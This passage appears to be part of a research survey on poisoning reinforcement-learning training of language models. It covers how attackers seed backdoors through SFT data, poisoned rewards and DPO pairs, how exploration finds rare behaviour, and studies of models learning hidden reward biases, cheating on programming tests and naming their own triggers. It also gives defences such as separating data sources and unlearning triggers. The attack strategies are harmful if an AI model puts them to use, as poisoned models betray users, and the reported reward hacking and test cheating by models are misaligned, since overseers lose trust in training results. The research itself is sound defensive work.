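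In the seeded runs, where the SFT data contained the behavior, PPO with the same settings and the same 5% reward poisoning succeeded in the three larger models. LoRA, the larger $\beta$ and the reward model's errors were therefore not enough to block the attack by themselves. It is unclear whether the reward model started from the poisoned SFT model, as Rando and Tramèr's did. If so, seeding changed the reward model as well as the policy.

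Offline training also lacks the feedback loop that makes on-policy training dangerous once a behavior has appeared. In on-policy training, the push toward the behavior starts at its weakest and grows as the behavior becomes common, because more of the policy's responses earn the reward. Under DPO, each poisoned pair has its strongest effect at the start, when the policy equals its reference, and the effect fades as the policy learns the pair.

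Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B, the hardest model to poison, for up to five epochs of DPO. The rate at which it mentioned the targets rose by less than 10 points and sometimes fell between epochs. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' seeded best-of-n runs, by contrast, several rates multiplied in every round. An attacker can therefore benefit from combining an offline stage that introduces the behavior with an on-policy stage that makes it more frequent.

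### Keeping the sources apart

The simplest defense is to get the SFT examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts from different sources. If one public dataset supplies all three, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, one contributor can seed the behavior, corrupt the reward and place the trigger in the training prompts. With separate sources, an attacker must compromise at least two and use the same trigger in both. Sanderson and colleagues' experiment with different triggers suggests that two attackers would rarely do this by accident.

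Separation doesn't help if a single stage is enough. Poisoned DPO pairs need no seed, so a developer who adds a DPO stage with untrusted data gives the attacker a way in that doesn't depend on what the policy samples. If the DPO data is trustworthy, the stage is a defense. In the three-stage experiment, it removed the seed before the poisoned reward could reinforce it.

Testing each stage alone would have been misleading for the PPO attack, because the backdoor would have vanished with only the SFT data poisoned and never appeared with only the reward model's data poisoned. To learn how vulnerable a recipe is, developers have to plant their own trigger in several stages at once, run the whole recipe, and measure the result. They can use Sanderson and colleagues' grids as a template, although each cell requires a full training run.

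A developer looking for a real attacker's backdoor doesn't know the trigger, but seeding makes the backdoor easier to find. The poisoned reward works only if the reinforcement learning set contains triggered prompts, and a seeded policy will comply with them before PPO begins. If 5% of the prompts contain the trigger and the policy complies with 90% of those, a sample of 1,000 responses to the training prompts would include about 45 harmful ones. Responses to a standard safety test would include almost none. A developer who had trained the policy to refuse would have good reason to check what those 45 prompts had in common.

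Once the developer knows the trigger, removing the backdoor is easy. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama-3-8B on prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal responses. Its mentions of Trump fell from 7,397 in 8,552 responses to 18, fewer than the clean model produced.

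## Whether exploration in current reinforcement learning finds rare behavior

Most of the thresholds so far come from small models and short runs. Leading developers now train for much longer, on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer runs draw more samples, and reasoning may make those samples less random, so both could let training learn rarer behavior.

If nothing else changes, a larger run can learn rarer behaviors. Going by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' count of successful groups, a run of a million responses has even odds of learning a behavior that initially appears in about 3.5 of every 100,000 responses, and a run of a billion has even odds for one that appears in about 3.5 of every 100 million. The string of twelve random letters would still be very unlikely to be found. Even if the policy put one random string into every response, a billion responses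 would have about a one in 95 million chance of containing the right one.

This calculation assumes that the behavior doesn't become rarer while the run goes on.

### Rare behavior can become rarer

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that reinforcement learning often reduces the share of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout training, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the untrained model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 11.6% to 29.4% on a single attempt but fell from 66.9%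 to 60.7% in 256 attempts. The Llama model's share solved in 256 attempts rose slightly on this benchmark.

They attribute this to problems sharing parameters, so that an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probability of others. They tracked the correct solutions that the untrained model had written to the training problems, and found that the policy gave them lower and lower probabilities during training. In the clearest case, the Qwen models initially solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, so it replaced code, although code had been more accurate on Minerva.

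An attacker's behavior could disappear in the same way if it earns a bonus on a few prompts but gets less reward than other responses on most of them. Suppose each step samples 1,000 responses, and the behavior starts at a frequency of one in a million and halves in frequency every 500 steps. The expected number of examples of the behavior is at most 0.72, however long the run lasts. Without the decline, a million steps would contain about 1,000 examples.

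The halving time is invented, and real declines may be much slower. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments, the rare behavior also became rarer on the normal training budget, but most of the longer runs learned it. A poisoned feature that can appear in a good answer, such as a company's name, also has less competition than a problem-solving method does.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the losses by training only on problems where the policy's most likely answer was wrong, and by penalizing the policy for losing the untrained model's responses. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 71.7% of Minerva problems within 256 attempts each. The ordinary KL penalty did little to prevent the losses, because it hardly penalizes a policy for no longer producing responses it used to produce. A developer who adopts such methods to keep the policy's answers varied may also preserve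 an uncommon behavior that a poisoned reward could later reinforce.

### Questions the untrained model never answered

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of comparisons. It tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on the same questions in mathematics, logic, science, factual knowledge and programming. Models usually made 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt passed the check. In every overall comparison, the number of questions a model could no longer solve after training was larger than the number it newly solved. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, gained 48 questions and lost 175.

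These totals overstate the evidence for a limit, because the untrained models had already solved most of the questions, so more questions could go from solved to unsolved than the reverse. The table divides each count by the number of questions that could have changed in that direction.

| Trained model | Solved before training | Of these, lost | Never solved before training | Of these, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
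| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |

For the three larger models, an unsolved question was more likely to become solved than a solved question was to become unsolved. Some changes in both directions are due to chance. A question with a success rate of one in 8,192 has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 8,192 attempts, so it could easily be counted as solved in one test and unsolved in the next.

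The evidence that reinforcement learning rarely lets a model solve questions it couldn't solve before is still fairly strong, since the gains never exceeded 6% of the unsolved questions in the table. But Wu and colleagues also found that it greatly amplifies answers the untrained model could already produce. On a hard graph-coloring task, a ProRL model's accuracy on one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. A similar gain would help an attacker whose target behavior starts at 12%.

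They also compared reinforcement learning with SFT, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and using the same 103,000 problems. With 256 attempts per question, SFT solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them. This fits the fact that SFT learns from written text and reinforcement learning learns from the model's own samples. However, each benchmark question needs its own answer, whereas a poisoned feature such as a company's name earns the same bonus on every prompt where it appears.

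### Problems with no success in 128 attempts

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained the policy directly on problems it could hardly ever solve, which is closer to the poisoning case. They took 256 mathematics problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained the model on them with GRPO in groups of eight.

In these experiments, two standard ways of encouraging exploration failed to make more problems solvable than ordinary GRPO did. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less certain about its next token. The other was looser clipping, which lets a rare success raise the probability of its tokens by more in a single update. Both made the policy's choice of tokens more random, and with the entropy bonus the randomness grew out of control early in training. A correct solution can take thousands of tokens, and adding randomness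 to each of them mostly yields incoherent text.

Qu and colleagues then added the opening of a human-written solution to half of the training prompts and told the policy to continue from there. They chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success. They never trained the policy to imitate the human text. The table shows how the policy did on the same problems without the added opening.

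| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard problems, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy problems, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary GRPO learned to solve some of the hard problems, so not every problem the selection rule picked was beyond the reach of training. Zero successes in 128 attempts shows only that a problem's success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and the average turned out to be 0.57%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 4.5% of the time, so one pass over the 256 problems would include about 11 groups to learn from. When Qu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the policy learned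 the solution quickly.

Easy problems made the hard ones much harder to learn. When training included 1,000 easy problems, the policy solved only 2.2% of the hard ones on one attempt, because the updates came mainly from problems that already earned rewards. Rare poisoned behavior may be hard to learn for the same reason in a large training set that offers many other ways to earn reward.

Guidance removed most of this obstacle, and an attacker who writes some of the training prompts could imitate it. The effect carried over to prompts without guidance, apparently because the policy restated the given steps in its own words. When Qu and colleagues told it not to restate or rework those steps, it solved more of the guided problems and fewer of the unguided ones. A prompt that contains the start of the behavior an attacker wants might therefore teach the policy to produce that behavior on prompts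 without the start, as long as the policy repeats some of it in its response. None of these experiments tested this with a poisoned reward.

A model fine-tuned to imitate the human solutions solved only 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, worse than reinforcement learning alone. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, needed only about 90 examples to make their models comply after a trigger. Their models could already write the kind of text the attack called for, whereas a few pages of solutions do not teach a model to solve hard mathematics. Attackers usually want simpler behavior like this, so poisoned features should be easier to seed than the mathematics results suggest.

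### What a model can learn about its grader

Entropy bonuses make the policy's choices more random without favoring any particular behavior. A model that has information about the reward can target the rewarded behavior, and how often it samples that behavior then depends much more on how often it uses the information than on how common the behavior is in ordinary text.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, and generated about 520,000 documents in which a fictional Oxford study had discovered the biases. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, then used SFT and reinforcement learning to reward 47 of the biases. The other five appeared only in the documents.

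Training on the documents taught the model their contents. On multiple-choice questions about the fictional study and its findings, the probability it gave to correct answers rose from 42% to 90%. The next table shows how often the model applied a bias in responses where it could have.

| Biases | Before training | After documents | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
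| 47 that the training rewarded | 23% | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| 5 that it never rewarded | 17% | 20% | 34% | 45% |

The documents alone barely changed the model's behavior, partly because Marks and colleagues put a special marker before each one to keep the model from writing similar text in ordinary conversation. Without the marker, the documents did raise the rates. Some of the 47 rewarded biases are ordinary habits, such as writing "the 20th century" instead of "the 1900s", which probably explains much of the 23% starting rate.

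The five unrewarded biases became more common during reinforcement learning, rising from 34% to 45%. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the same five finished at 20%. The model had learned a general tendency to do what it had read that reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for during training. Anthropic later repeated the three training stages on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

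To check that SFT had not accidentally taught the biases, Marks and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly after training on the documents, without SFT. They had to leave out the special marker, because with it the model applied the biases too rarely to explore them well. Reinforcement learning then increased the use of both rewarded and unrewarded biases. With neither documents nor SFT, the model learned poorly from the same kind of reward. This is good evidence that giving a model information about the reward can lead it to produce the first samples that training needs.

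The marker matters for poisoning because it shows that a model can hold the information and still fail to use it often enough. Marks and colleagues produced the SFT examples by instructing the model to maximize its reward score and plan its answer in a hidden scratchpad. After they removed the instruction and the plans, the average rewarded bias appeared in 31% of the examples where it could have appeared. A policy that already reasons about how to score well might do something similar without the instruction, but these experiments did not test that.

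### What researchers had to supply before models found the exploit

The 2025 Anthropic study that Golechha and colleagues built on used production training environments. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic first gave the model information about the programming exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, so the study may not show whether exploration alone would have found them.

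Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced both methods on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their programming environment had three loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In one set of runs, the system prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most settings of the KL penalty. The researchers also tested six versions of the prompt that differed in their attitude toward cheating. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged cheating and latest when the prompt forbade it. The growth equation would predict this order if the wording changed the starting rate.

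In another set of runs, the prompt contained no hints, and the models had trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes. Before reinforcement learning, these models cheated at a very low rate, while the original models never cheated. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, in two runs each. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, except when the researchers inadvertently combined the documents with hints in the prompt.

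The documents alone were not enough for the Olmo models, which learned only after Golechha and colleagues also loosened the clipping and used larger groups of responses. Looser clipping had not helped Qu and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, and looser clipping lets each success change the policy more. In the programming environment, the same few tricks worked on every problem, so a success on one problem helped the models learn the others. Since Golechha and colleagues changed both settings together, it is unclear which one mattered.

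They also got more consistent cheating by switching to much harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%. Lyu and colleagues had similarly found that worthless answers took over on hard problems but not on easy ones.

### Exploits that nobody supplied

Some exploits arise without help, such as OpenAI's goblins and the longer answers of Singhal and colleagues' models. But most of the exploits described so far are behaviors that the policy already produced in every batch or nearly every batch.

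At the rate at which Lyu and colleagues' policy naturally gave worthless answers, one of their runs would contain roughly eight, and a run a hundred times longer would contain about 835. Each kind of worthless answer had earned a few hundred rewards before it took over, so the longer run might learn one without help. But the 835 answers would be spread over as many as 14 kinds, and the judge would reject some of them.

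In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning is becoming harder. That fits the expectation that larger runs and more capable models find more exploits, but it does not show how rare those exploits were when training began.

### Which features a model could guess

The three features from the first section differ in how much a reasoning model could work out for itself. Learning to write longer answers needs no exploration, but reasoning could still speed it up. People have written a great deal about reward models that favor long and flattering answers, and a model that tries to please its grader could start by using that knowledge. Marks and colleagues' model exploited fictional biases described only in synthetic documents, so widely discussed real ones should be at least as usable.

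The soft-drink company is harder to find. A model that thinks about what its grader rewards has no reason to consider one particular company unless a document or prompt points to it, but it could guess. If it named a random brand out of 10,000 in 1% of its responses, each brand would appear about once in a million responses. A run of a billion responses would then contain about 1,000 mentions of the company, enough to matter even without such a clue.

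The same habit of guessing is useless for the twelve-letter string. If the policy tried a random string in 1% of its responses, it would find the right one about once in $10^{19}$ responses. Even a more intelligent model would have to be shown the string, because it couldn't infer it from anything else it knows.

The attacker could put the string in a document. Marks and colleagues gave their trained model news articles, one of them about a newly discovered reward-model bias, and asked a question about a different article. The model often applied the new bias in its answer, and did so more often than when the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers. A policy with this tendency might copy even a random string if its prompt included a claim that the grader rewards it. This would again require the attacker to control the training text or prompts.

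### A trigger that the model has already seen

Experiments on backdoored models show how much difference earlier training on a string makes, but also that this training is not enough by itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* used poisoned SFT examples to plant a one-word trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a short phrase in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. It then asked each model to name its own trigger, allowing up to 200 guesses on each of 100 requests. The best guess was scored by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match.

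Both models scored 0. SFT trains a model to write only the response, so the examples had taught the models to react to the trigger but not to produce it. An attacker who wants the policy to write a particular string therefore has to put it in the responses, since a string that appears only in the prompts becomes a prompt trigger.

The researchers next added reversed examples, which trained the model to write the prompt, including the trigger, that led to a given harmful response. The scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request. If these were exact matches, the models produced their triggers on two to four of the 100 requests, or in roughly one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 guesses. Earlier work had more success with reversed examples on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, though on simpler backdoors.

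Reinforcement learning then took the models from these rare guesses to naming their triggers reliably, with most of the improvement coming suddenly over a few steps. The reward was based on how often the poisoned model complied when each guess was tested on ten harmful requests, with a penalty for long guesses and no comparison with the true trigger. The researchers also had to feed saved high-scoring guesses back into the batches.

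An unpoisoned model should fail at this task because it would have no special tendency to guess the trigger, and a correct guess would not unlock anything, so it would get no more reward than most other words. However, the one-word trigger is a familiar computing term and the trigger phrase names a year, so an unpoisoned model might guess either by chance. A string of twelve random letters would make a cleaner test. If training on reversed examples made a model write such a string once in 10,000 responses, a run of a million responses would contain about 100 examples, while a model without that training would almost certainly produce none.
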